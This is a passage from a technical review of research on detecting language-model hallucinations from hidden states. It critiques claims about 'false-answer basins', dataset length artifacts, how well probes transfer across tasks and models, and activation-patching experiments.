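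The proof's remaining gaps are smaller. Its last step drops the error term, C. With C included, each layer turns a ball of radius r into one of radius αr + C, so the radius approaches C/(1 − α) instead of zero. The proof also assumes that each layer maps its centre exactly onto the next layer's centre. But the centres are averages, and a nonlinear function doesn't usually map the average of its inputs to the average of its outputs. For example, if a layer squares its input, the states 1 and 3 average to 2, which maps to 4, but the states themselves map to 1 and 9, which average to 5.

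So contraction is an empirical question, and the limited evidence doesn't favour it. Clusters of hidden states in GPT-2 stretched from layer to layer, as the previous section described. An appendix to the preprint plots how evenly the models spread their attention, but only for uninformative contexts, where even attention seems most likely anyway.

### Three kinds of task

The theory's most testable prediction concerns the type of question. Cherukuri and Varshney compare how widely the two groups of hidden states spread, using the variance ratio:

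ρ = variance of correct answers' states / variance of false answers' states

The variance here is the average squared distance from the group's own centroid. A ratio well above 1 means that the false answers bunch together while the correct ones spread out, as one would expect if false answers collapsed to a default state. (The rival account from Liang and colleagues suggests nearly the reverse, since they hold that learned facts form the basins.)

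The theory predicts that correct and false answers separate on factoid questions but overlap on summaries and popular misconceptions. A factoid question has one right answer, so a model that lacks it has nothing else to encode and falls back on the default. A summary has a huge number of acceptable versions, so correct and false summaries should both spread widely, and ρ should be close to 1. If the training text often repeated a misconception, such as a false belief about cracking one's knuckles, the model retrieves it the same way it retrieves a true belief.

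Cherukuri and Varshney concede that their account of collapse fails in this third case, where "confident, incorrect memories exist". This is a large limitation for a theory of confident errors, because the proposed collapse then applies only when the model lacks an answer, not when it has learned a wrong one.

The measured ratios fit the predicted pattern fairly well. On Llama 3.2 1B, ρ was 4.55 for HaluEval's question-answering set and 10.00 for MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. It was 1.45 for HaluEval's summaries and 1.16 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The contrast was weaker on Gemma 2 2B, where ρ was 1.82 for HaluEval's question-answering set and 1.01 for its summaries.

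The theorem that should explain this pattern points the other way. It puts a lower bound on the ratio,

ρ ≥ C log₂(|A| + 1)

where |A| is the number of valid answers and C is a constant that depends on the model. With one valid answer the logarithm is 1, and with 1,000 acceptable summaries it is about 10. The bound therefore rises as tasks become more open-ended, while the measured ratio falls. Strictly speaking, the data don't violate the bound, because a small enough C satisfies it everywhere. But if a summary has 1,000 valid versions, the 1.45 that Llama 3.2 1B scored on summaries forces C below about 0.15. The theorem then guarantees only that ρ is at least 0.15 or so on factoid questions, which would hold even if the false answers were six times as spread out as the correct ones. C could vary between tasks, but then the formula would predict nothing about them.

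The theorem also conflates two kinds of variety. |A| counts the valid answers to a single question, but the variance is measured across thousands of questions. Correct answers to factoid questions would spread out simply because each question has a different answer.

For misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney propose a separate basin for each false belief. They prove that if the false answers have several distinct centres, assigning each hidden state to the nearest centre divides the space into cells with flat boundaries, called a Voronoi partition. This is true of any distinct points in any space, so it is not evidence that hidden states move toward the centres. The proof also assumes that the false answers form separate bell-shaped clusters, one per misconception.

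An accompanying algorithm is supposed to determine whether there is one basin or several. It clusters the false answers' states and reports several basins if the variance within clusters is a small enough share of the total. However, clustering reduces that share even when the data have no clusters. If points lie evenly along a line, each half of the line has a quarter of the original variance, so the algorithm would report two basins at any threshold above 0.25. The preprint also plots compact, well-separated groups of TruthfulQA errors, but those groups might reflect the questions' subjects.

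The theory also requires correct answers to lie outside the default basin. Cherukuri and Varshney argue in a lemma that if correct answers are on average at least a distance D from the centre, the chance that one lies within r of it is at most r/D. They cite Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, but the lemma requires a limit on how often it can be far below. Suppose 90% of correct answers are exactly at the centre and the other 10% are at a distance of 10. The average distance is then 1, so the lemma implies that at most 10% of correct answers lie within 0.1 of the centre, when in fact 90% do.

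### What the scores show

These problems with the proofs don't affect the measurements. Cherukuri and Varshney recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. They used 70% of each dataset to compute one centroid for correct answers and one for false answers. For each hidden state in the remaining 30%, they divided its distance to the correct centroid by its distance to the false one, and ranked the answers by this ratio. The table gives the resulting AUROC at the best layer, averaged over three random splits. FEVER is a collection of claims to verify. A dash means the preprint lists no result.

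| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue | FEVER | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.670 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.663 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.727 | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.669 | 0.771 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.704 | – | – | – | 0.939 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.571 | – | – | – | 0.944 |

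On HaluEval questions and MuSiQue, correct and false answers separate almost completely in three of the four small models, often in very early layers. Llama 3.2 1B reaches 1.000 on MuSiQue after layer 1 and 0.983 on HaluEval questions after layer 3. Scores are lower on summaries, at 0.51 to 0.68, and on TruthfulQA, at 0.61 to 0.77 on the small models.

Cherukuri and Varshney also mark whether each combination of model and dataset has a basin. The combinations they mark as having one are those with an AUROC above about 0.70. "Basin" is therefore a label for separability here, and two clusters under the identity map from the opening section would also qualify.

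The centre is also defined differently. The theory uses the average state over uninformative prompts, whereas these measurements use the average state over labelled false answers, which is close to the false answers by construction. A test for collapse to the default would have to measure whether false answers, but not correct ones, move closer to the average over uninformative prompts from layer to layer.

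One appendix reports how often states entered the false region and how often they then left it. Cherukuri and Varshney present this as verifying the trapping theorem. But the theorem is about successive layers, and they took the measurements during generation, apparently at a single layer. A state may stay in the false region during generation because the false answer is now part of the input, as with the model that has already written "Yangon".

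### Larger models reverse the order

For the two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scores on HaluEval questions drop to 0.57 and 0.70, while scores on TruthfulQA rise to 0.94 on both. This is the opposite of the split the theory predicts, which has correct and false answers overlapping on TruthfulQA. In their discussion, Cherukuri and Varshney nonetheless describe TruthfulQA and summarisation as close to random across all models.

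Cherukuri and Varshney ran everything on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory and limited the larger models to 1,000 examples per dataset. The 95% interval for Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEval is 0.50 to 0.73, nearly twice as wide as normal for 300 test examples. The interval may be this wide because, as they mention, some runs had few usable examples left after they discarded invalid trajectories. Even so, the top of the interval is far below the small models' 0.98.

 

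The TruthfulQA result also looks fragile in light of *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,634 TruthfulQA answers. Three classifiers trained on the model's hidden states scored between 0.63 and 0.66. Across twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, each classifier's average score was between 0.67 and 0.72.

The two studies may have used answers from different sources. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the dataset's own true and false answers. Cherukuri and Varshney's appendix contains a prompt for GPT-4 to grade a model's response to a TruthfulQA question, which suggests that the models generated those answers, although elsewhere they write that all labels come from the datasets. If the models did generate them, the comparison between tasks also compares answers given to a model with answers it generated.

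The low HaluEval score is just as puzzling, because the text of the answers reveals which are false, and a larger model receives the same text. The choice of hidden states may partly explain the score. On Llama 3.3 70B, again with HaluEval's own answers in the input, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got 0.96 from a classifier that averaged hidden states over all tokens and compared several layers, but only 0.54 from one that used just the last token at one layer.

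### Answers that differ in more than truth

Cherukuri and Varshney's template for HaluEval gives the question, then an answer from the dataset. According to *CHORD* (2026), each item in this set has one right answer and one hallucinated answer. The 20,000 examples in the experiment would therefore fit 10,000 questions, each used once with each answer. In that case, the hidden states show how the model processes true and false statements it didn't write.

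In *HaluEval* (2023), people wrote the correct answers and an automatic two-step process generated the false ones. For this reason, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* excludes HaluEval from its tests. The correct answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average, and a rule that always picks the shortest candidate scores 95.9 out of 100. A classifier given only the words an answer contains reaches an AUROC of 0.966 without using a language model. This is close to the 0.98 reached with hidden states, so the hidden states may add very little.

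Cues like these could also produce the high variance ratio. Cherukuri and Varshney read the hidden state of the last token. If most correct answers are bare names and most false ones are full sentences, the names would end in many different tokens, while nearly all the sentences would end in a full stop, whose vector varies little between contexts in the early layers. The false answers would then form a tight cluster and the correct ones a loose cluster by layer 3, without any collapse toward a default state. This is only a conjecture, but ending every answer with the same token could test it.

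The perfect scores on MuSiQue are harder to believe. A single layer can pass some information from the context to the last token, but it is very unlikely to work out an answer that depends on several linked facts. The 4,834 examples are consistent with 2,417 items, each with a true and a false version. MuSiQue is a question-answering benchmark and doesn't supply hallucinated answers, so the false versions had to be made. A perfect score after one layer suggests that the method used to make them introduced obvious differences in the text.

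Cherukuri and Varshney cut every input at 512 tokens, which also casts doubt on the perfect MuSiQue score. Their MuSiQue template puts the paragraphs before the question and the answer. If the software cut from the end, it could have removed the answer whenever the context was long, and the perfect score would have to come from something else. The same limit might explain the weak results on summaries. If a long document came first and filled all 512 tokens, the correct and false examples would be identical after the cut, and any detector would score 0.5.

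A random split is a smaller concern. Kaplanski found that when prompts from one family appeared in both the training and test sets, predictions of a loop's final cluster looked 7 to 30 percentage points better than they should. A random split can similarly put one of HaluEval's paired answers in the training set and the other in the test set. But the two answers have opposite labels, and one example hardly moves a centroid averaged over thousands, so this probably didn't inflate the scores much.

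### When the model writes the answer

Answer length can help identify errors even when the model generates them itself. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three other datasets, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Length alone distinguished correct answers from hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73. This may be partly because refusals counted as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a name. Eigenscore, an established detector that measures how consistent a model's internal representations are across repeated answers, correlated with length at 0.83 on one model and 0.89 on the other.

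*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) controls for length by matching correct and false answers on it before comparing them. A detector that uses only length then scores between 0.50 and 0.53 across eight combinations of model and dataset. Applying the same matching to HaluEval would show how much the 0.98 depends on length, although it wouldn't remove differences in wording.

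A more thorough remedy is to let the model answer freely. *CHORD*, for example, gives the model the source passage and the question, and uses the dataset's false answer only to help grade the response. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu made a similar change on HaluEval with Llama 3.3 70B, their multi-layer classifier's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

The size of that drop is uncertain because the same classifier's score on HaluEval appears as 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64 in different tables of the preprint. The preprint also reports a score of 0.98 for a text-only baseline, but the baseline's formula compares each false answer with the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. The word-based classifier that scored 0.966 is better evidence of surface cues, because it needs only the answer.

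Some separation remains in freely written answers. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields with labels from an automated judge, the classifier averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. On RAGTruth, where human experts marked whether responses were faithful to their source passages, it scored 0.47 on Llama 3.3 70B, slightly worse than guessing. So hidden states can carry information about errors, but how much depends heavily on the dataset. Whether a boundary found on one dataset works on another is a separate question.

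### Pushing states toward the false centroid

Cherukuri and Varshney also tried to show that the false region causes errors. In the simplest version, they moved a correct answer's hidden state in a straight line toward the false centroid:

h_t = (1 − t)h + tμ_false

where t runs from 0 to 1. They trained a logistic classifier to tell correct states from false ones and recorded the probability of "false" that it assigned along the way.

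If the groups are well separated, that probability must rise. A logistic classifier converts a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability, and this sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line. If the sum goes from −5 at the correct state to 5 at the false centroid, the probability rises from 0.7% to 50% at the midpoint and 99.3% at the end. This 148-fold increase is steepest in the middle, so it looks like a basin boundary, but it would also appear if the layers did nothing.

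Comparing this push with one in a random direction and one at right angles to the original shows that the direction affects the classifier's output. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so a push that way would have little effect whether or not there were a basin.

A better version of the experiment adds the push inside the model during generation, so later layers can respond to it. But it uses only five prompts and again measures the outcome by the classifier's probability. Layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so an added vector tends to persist, and the classifier could detect it even if the model's answer didn't change. Grading the answers would be more informative, although with five prompts, one changed answer would move the error rate by 20 percentage points.

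The proposed steering method pushes hidden states away from the false centroid and toward the correct one. For each input, it first runs the model and measures how close the hidden state comes to the false centroid and how much that distance changes from one layer to the next. A fitted function turns these measurements into a strength, λ. The method then adds λ times the difference between the correct and false centroids to the hidden states at the chosen layers. It aims to push hardest where the risk of a false answer looks highest, because a constant push often makes correct answers worse.

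Cherukuri and Varshney report that this reduced hallucination on HaluEval questions in three small models and on MuSiQue in one. By default, however, their hallucination probabilities come from the classifier, and moving a state toward the correct centroid lowers that probability for the same geometric reason as before. The change in distance from one layer to the next may be the most useful part of the method, since it measures contraction directly. Comparing this change between correct and false answers matched for length and wording would test the theory better than any AUROC.

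Akarlar, who describes their framework as concurrent work, avoids the problem of differently worded questions by patching between runs of the same prompt. The outcome measured is the answer itself.

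## Does a separation found on one task hold on another?

A separation found on one task holds only partly on others. Detectors of false answers often work on tasks similar to the one they were trained on, but much less well on different tasks. In the broadest comparison, the model's output probabilities could account for most of the detectors' success on new tasks. If every hallucination fell into one region of hidden states, a boundary learned from trivia questions should also pick out false summaries. Current detectors haven't found such a boundary, but one could exist that they failed to learn.

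### How to read a transfer table

To test whether a separation holds on another task, researchers train a detector on dataset A and score it on dataset B without adjusting it. They need to compare that score with the score of a detector trained on B, which shows how much signal there was to find. They also need to compare it with a measure that uses only the model's output, such as output entropy, to see how much of that signal was available without looking inside the model.

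Suppose the hidden states of correct and false answers each scatter in a bell curve with a spread of one unit, and the two groups' centroids are two units apart. A detector that points straight from one centroid to the other has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the centroids in a new dataset lie along a line at an angle θ to the detector's direction, only part of the gap counts and the AUROC becomes

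Φ(2 cos θ / √2)

This is 0.76 at 60°, 0.50 at 90° and 0.08 at 180°, where the detector ranks nearly everything backwards.

Suppose we have two trivia sets and a set of summaries, and we train the detector on the first trivia set. The table gives its AUROC under three explanations. The middle column covers the case where false summaries differ from correct ones in a direction perpendicular to the one that separates false trivia answers from correct ones. The last column covers the case where the detector has learned only answer length, and false answers are longer than correct ones in the first trivia set and the summaries but shorter in the second trivia set.

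| Tested on | One region for all errors | One region per kind of task | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trivia set | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second trivia set | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Summaries | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The first row doesn't distinguish between the explanations, so a high score within one dataset is little evidence for one over another. If false answers were longer in all three datasets, the last column would match the first. Good transfer is therefore informative only when the datasets don't share a surface cue.

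Even an AUROC of 0.92 on every dataset wouldn't establish that false answers share a single region, because AUROC depends only on how answers rank within each dataset. Along the detector's direction, correct trivia answers might average 0 and false ones 2, while correct summaries average 10 and false ones 12. The detector could score 0.92 on both tasks, but a boundary at 1 would label almost every summary false. The tasks would share a direction from true to false, but their false answers would lie in different places. To test for a shared region, researchers would have to keep both the direction and the threshold fixed across tasks.

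### Where in the answer the signal sits

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether a separation found on one dataset holds on another, using ten datasets with Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and an instruction-tuned version of each. They count any error as a hallucination, including wrong arithmetic and biased readings of a pronoun. The models wrote both the true and the false answers, unlike in HaluEval, where the two come from different authors.

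The researchers first looked for the best token to probe. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word changes whether the response is right. They trained logistic classifiers on the MLP output at one layer and one token. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, probing the last token of the exact answer instead of the last token of the response raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic problems.

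A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76 on TriviaQA. That hidden state is the same whichever answer follows, so the score must reflect how likely the model is to get the question right.

### What carries over between tasks

For each test dataset, Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on it, trained probes at that position on the other nine datasets, and scored them. Most scores were above 0.5, but little remained after the researchers subtracted the score of a baseline that uses only the model's output, namely the lowest logit (raw score) the model gave to any token of the exact answer.

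Most exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among three datasets that rely on recalling facts, and among several that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. This conclusion corresponds to the middle column of the table.

They report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so no score can fall below 0.5, and the 0.08 in the table would appear as 0.92. They chose this to credit signals that reverse between datasets. But if the datasets shared a region, the signal should keep the same direction, while a length cue might reverse. This scoring was generous to the probes, so their failure to beat the baseline is more convincing.

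Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's is less conclusive. Two detectors can both score 0.75 while catching different errors, so a probe that only matches the baseline may still contain new information. Combining the two and checking whether the score improves would be a better test.

Later results depend heavily on the detector. *TriLens* (2026) applies the model's final readout to the hidden states at each layer and measures the entropy of the resulting probabilities. Across four benchmarks, it averaged 0.907 on the benchmark used for training and 0.848 on the others. SAPLMA, an established classifier that takes hidden states as input, averaged 0.778 and 0.678 on the same benchmarks. TriLens measures confidence layer by layer, so its success fits the finding that confidence carries over between tasks better than other signals do.

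Transfer was worst in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), where both linear probes and more elaborate detectors scored close to random when moved between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, depending on the model, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so sharing a type of task didn't guarantee transfer. The higher question-answering scores may come largely from surface cues, because most of HaluEval's false answers can be recognized by their wording.

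### How a shared signal can fail to transfer

A detector trained on one dataset can miss a signal in another even when the signal is present in both. Suppose false answers in dataset A differ from correct ones by three units in length and by one unit in a direction that tracks truth, with the same one-unit spread as before. The best linear detector gives length three times the weight of truth and scores 0.99 on A. In dataset B, false and correct answers have the same length and differ only in the truth direction, still by one unit. The detector from A scores 0.59 on B because it relies mostly on length, which was the easier cue to learn in A. A detector trained on B would score 0.76.

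A probe with thousands of inputs can also fit noise. With default settings, the probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.09 to 0.20 higher on their training data than on test data. Compressing the hidden states to 512 components before training the probes cut the gap to about 0.01.

Two detectors can respond to related signals while using different parts of the network. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) selected a small set of neurons in Gemma 3 4B for each of three question-answering datasets. The sets for BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (general knowledge) had no neurons in common, but detectors trained on either dataset still performed better than chance on the other.

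### Reading the change between layers

A hidden state holds a lot of information about the words in the text, which could be why probes learn cues specific to a dataset. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tried to remove some of it by using the displacement between layers instead of the position:

d = h(next layer) − h(this layer)

Anything that stays the same from one layer to the next cancels out. An LSTM, a small network that processes sequences, took in the displacements for every token and layer in order. The tests were mostly multiple-choice. Llama 3.1 8B processed the question with one candidate answer at a time, and the detector scored each candidate, so the model hadn't written the errors itself.

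*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, a follow-up from the same institute, reran the displacement detector on a slightly different set of benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on benchmarks not used in training.

| Trained on | Linear probe, original | Displacement, original | Linear probe, rerun | Displacement, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
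| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 64.1 | 63.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| Social IQa | 59.2 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 |

The displacement detector beat the single-layer probe in every comparison in the original study and in five of six in the rerun, so its advantage seems real. On Qwen2.5-14B, it led by 9 to 17 points in the original study. Its absolute scores are less certain. When trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 82.2% in the original and 62.2% in the rerun. Differences in training or scoring might explain this 20-point gap, but it is larger than any of the advantages in the table.

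One score in the original is also odd. The detector trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the detector trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. Training on a different task can occasionally work better than training on the same one, but a lead of about 12 points needs an explanation.

Much of the improvement seems to come from using every token and layer in order, and displacement may not be the main reason for it. When Damirchi and colleagues trained the same LSTM on raw hidden states from ARC-Challenge, it averaged 83.6% on unseen benchmarks, better than with displacements. After training on OpenBookQA, it averaged 69.9% with raw hidden states and 76.8% with displacements. When they used displacements from only the middle layer, the average after training on ARC-Challenge fell to 70.4%, about the same as the linear probe.

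Length could still be helping. The follow-up tested for this by always choosing the shortest candidate, which was right 9.8% of the time on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Every benchmark it kept was below chance on this test, which the follow-up treats as reassuring. But a score far below chance may mean that correct answers tend to be longer, and a cue that points the same way on many benchmarks would transfer well. (Ties in length could also lower the score.)

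The follow-up then restored some information about position, which raised the ARC-Challenge average from 63.2% to 75.2%. It also took detectors trained on reasoning questions and tested them on FACTOR, where each wrong option changes one fact in a correct text. The improved detector chose correctly 52% to 70% of the time across three collections. Picking the option with the highest probability under the language model did better on all three, at 58% to 75%. On the reasoning benchmarks, the detector did better, averaging 73.1% against 55.1% for the model's probabilities. So hidden states can carry transferable information that the output probabilities miss, but in this comparison the evidence for it was stronger on reasoning questions than on isolated facts.

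None of these scores measures attraction. Suppose a layer adds the vector (1, 0) to the state of every false answer and (0, 1) to the state of every correct one. A displacement detector would score perfectly, and might do so on every dataset, but the distance between the states of any two false answers wouldn't change. Damirchi and colleagues called their signal "geometric invariants" in the original preprint and, more cautiously, "structural patterns" in the version published in July 2026.

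### Two kinds of transfer between models

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), researchers ran each of five models on text the others had written and applied a probe to its hidden states. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own text.

This counts against the idea that such probes detect a basin the writer fell into. The model processing the text didn't generate the false words, yet the probe can detect them from that model's hidden states almost as well as if it had. The probe is more likely responding to signs of falsehood in the text, or to a mismatch between the text and what the model has stored.

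The pilot study in *CHORD* trained detectors on one model's hidden states and applied them directly to another's. Their performance fell to near chance when they were transferred between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The hidden-state vectors have the same number of entries in all three models, but training gives no reason to expect the 500th entry to mean the same thing in each. We would therefore expect the detectors to fail even if every model had the same arrangement of basins.

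### Different errors within one task

Errors can differ within a single task. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and grouped the questions by the pattern of responses. In one group, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, so these errors are confident in the sense of being consistent across samples. In another group, it gave more than ten different answers.

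The researchers then trained probes to distinguish each group from all the others, using the hidden states of a single answer. On trivia, the AUROC across the four models was 0.84 to 0.90 for the group with many answers but only 0.59 to 0.67 for the consistently wrong group, so scattered guessing was much easier to recognise than a repeated mistake. On arithmetic problems, repeated mistakes were at least as easy to recognise as scattered guessing on all four models.

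They also used their correctness probe to choose among the 30 answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the instruction-tuned Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once, and the probe chose "Blaenavon". Across questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. All 30 answers respond to the same question, so its topic and wording can't explain the probe's advantage over random choice.

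## Can one sampled word commit a model to a false answer?

One sampled word can decide whether the rest of an answer is true, because every later word is computed from a text that contains it. Akarlar makes the stronger claim that a false word sends the hidden states into a basin that is hard to leave. The published counts don't support this. After the intervention that was meant to reveal the basin, about two-thirds of runs ended with a false answer, whether they had started correct or false. A formula by two physicists describes more clearly how the text already written could commit a model to an answer, but their tests mostly concern undesirable text, not false text.

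### Twenty answers to the same prompt

Akarlar compares completions that differ only in the random draws, as Mistral's repeated answers about the Welsh town did. The April 2026 preprint has one author and tests one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model completed each of 61 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" produced 3 correct answers (Naypyidaw) and 17 false ones (Yangon).

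Akarlar calls a prompt "bifurcating" if at least two of its completions are correct and at least two are false. By this standard 27 of the 61 prompts bifurcated. The table is compiled from the preprint's prompt-by-prompt results.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Bifurcating | Average share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with a false premise | 14 | 12 | 50% |
| Invented person, place or theory | 22 | 8 | 89% |
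| Single fact | 14 | 4 | 23% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 9% |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| Several linked facts | 4 | 0 | 0% |

(The preprint's own summary lists 13 bifurcating prompts with false premises, which would bring the total to 28.)

A model can give few false answers without knowing the right ones. Six of the single-fact prompts were about US presidents. Of their 120 completions, 2 were correct, 9 were false and 109 contained none of the phrases that Akarlar had listed as right or wrong.

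Akarlar interprets bifurcating prompts as states close to the boundary between two basins. But if a model gives "Yangon" a probability of 0.85, about 17 of 20 samples will be "Yangon" whether or not there are any basins. Sampling shows only that both answers have a reasonable probability. Evidence for a basin has to come from what the model does after the word is sampled.

### After the first word

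For each bifurcating prompt, Akarlar saved six correct and six false runs and compared the two groups' average next-token probabilities at each step. Akarlar measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The divergence was exactly 0 before the first word. After one word, it ranged from 0.12 to 19.25 across the 25 prompts analysed and exceeded Akarlar's threshold of 0.5 for 23 of them. Akarlar describes this as an immediate, discontinuous commitment.

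The zero is guaranteed, because all the runs have the same prompt and the model hasn't sampled anything yet. The texts differ after the first sampled word. "Yangon" is a complete name, so a full stop or a comma is likely to follow it, whereas the second fragment of "Naypyidaw" almost has to follow the first. Any competent model would give very different probabilities in the two cases. Akarlar concedes that the method measures the consequences of the fork and not how it comes about.

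One of the preprint's examples counts against commitment at the first word. After "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," a false completion continues "it has a significant impact on local and regional climate". A correct one continues "it is called the Amazon River", which leaves the premise unchallenged, and only afterwards states that the river doesn't flow through Europe. Both completions begin with "it", so the first word didn't determine whether the answer would be false.

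The hidden states of correct and false runs moved further apart with every word. By the fifth word, the distance between the two groups' averages was more than 50 times their pooled standard deviation at every layer. For comparison, if that standard deviation is for a typical single coordinate, the averages of two groups of six drawn from the same bell curve in 1,536 dimensions would already be about 23 standard deviations apart, because small chance differences add up over so many coordinates. A growing separation is also expected when texts keep diverging.

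### Swapping states between runs

The causal evidence comes from activation patching between runs of the same prompt. Just after the first generated word, Akarlar put states from correct runs into false runs, and vice versa. Each layer had 24 trials in each direction, three for each of eight bifurcating prompts.

Inserting a correct state produced a correct answer in 33.3% of trials at the best layer (24) and 16.0% on average. Inserting a false state produced a false answer in 87.5% of trials at the best layer (20) and 68.5% on average. Akarlar concludes that the false basin is easy to enter and hard to leave, and calls this asymmetry the central finding.

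These percentages count different outcomes, though. One is the share of answers that ended correct and the other is the share that ended false. The preprint also lists how many trials at each layer ended as neither, which makes it possible to add up all the outcomes over the 28 layers:

| Run that was altered | State inserted | Ended correct | Ended false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | From a correct run | 107 (15.9%) | 452 (67.3%) | 113 (16.8%) |
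| Correct | From a false run | 104 (15.5%) | 457 (68.0%) | 111 (16.5%) |

The two rows are almost identical. If the false basin were hard to leave, runs that started false should have ended false more often than runs that started correct, and they didn't. (The listed layers average 68.0% for corruption, slightly below the 68.5% in the preprint's text.)

One of Akarlar's controls makes it unlikely that the original run and the inserted state have real but opposite effects that cancel out here. Swapping a state from one false run into another at layer 20 gave a correct answer in 12.5% of trials. Inserting a correct state instead therefore added only three or four percentage points on average, which leaves little for the original run to cancel.

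The simplest explanation is that the altered runs behaved like fresh samples from prompts that usually produce false answers. Without any patch, resampling the eight prompts gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. Akarlar uses that rate as the baseline for correction but reports no matching baseline for corruption, which would be how often a correct run ends in a false answer when it is left alone or disturbed arbitrarily. The Myanmar prompt produces a false answer in 85% of ordinary samples, close to the peak corruption rate of 87.5%. If such prompts are typical of the eight, almost any disturbance that made the model start afresh would look like corruption.

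The differences between layers look like chance. If every layer had the same true corruption rate, results from 24 trials per layer would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, and the reported figure is 9.1. For correction, the expected standard deviation is 7.5 points and the reported figure is 6.5. The highest of 28 such results would typically be about two standard deviations above the average. That would put it at roughly 87% for corruption and 31% for correction, almost exactly the reported peaks.

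The model's structure also gives a reason to expect little difference. Just after the first word, the two runs have identical prompts and differ only in the newest token. Once that token has the other run's hidden state, every remaining layer computes what it computed in the other run, so the next-token probabilities should be the same whichever layer the swap is made at. In this first pass, the later layers have no trace of the false word in their input, so they can't absorb a single correction and restore the false trajectory in the way Akarlar suggests. Any return to the false answer has to come through later tokens, which can still attend to the false word.

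### One condition, four results

Akarlar reports the same nominal condition, a single swap at layer 20 just after the first word, in four places:

| Where the result appears | Correction | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparison of steps | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Comparison of window lengths | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | – |

This spread undermines the claim that correction takes sustained intervention. The evidence for that claim is a rise in correction from 12.5% with a swap at one step to 33.3% with swaps at four consecutive steps. But in the control comparison, correction was also 33.3% with a single swap. Corruption rose with longer windows too, from 58.3% to 75.0%, although Akarlar holds that one disturbance is enough to corrupt an answer.

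The 33.3% in the comparison with controls differs from the 10.4% baseline (p = 0.025), but in the layer comparison that is the result for layer 24, the best of 28 layers. Layer 20's own 20.8% wouldn't be distinguishable from the baseline with so few trials. Akarlar does describe the best-layer results as exploratory and recommends choosing the layer in advance and running at least 100 trials per condition.

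A preliminary experiment in the preprint comes closer to testing whether small changes to the hidden state fade. Akarlar found a direction in the hidden states that identified false runs with about 80% accuracy and removed it during generation. The model still hallucinated, and the signal returned within two or three steps. A basin could have restored the state, but the model could just as well have recomputed the signal from the false words it had already generated. Only controlling the text would distinguish the two.

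### Control runs that would decide the matter

The most useful missing control is a swap between two correct runs of the same prompt. If about two-thirds of these runs also ended in a false answer, inserting a false state would not explain the corruption rate. If nearly all stayed correct, the false state would have an effect, and the near-identical rows in the table of outcomes would need another explanation. Letting correct runs continue from their second word without a swap would show how many go wrong on their own.

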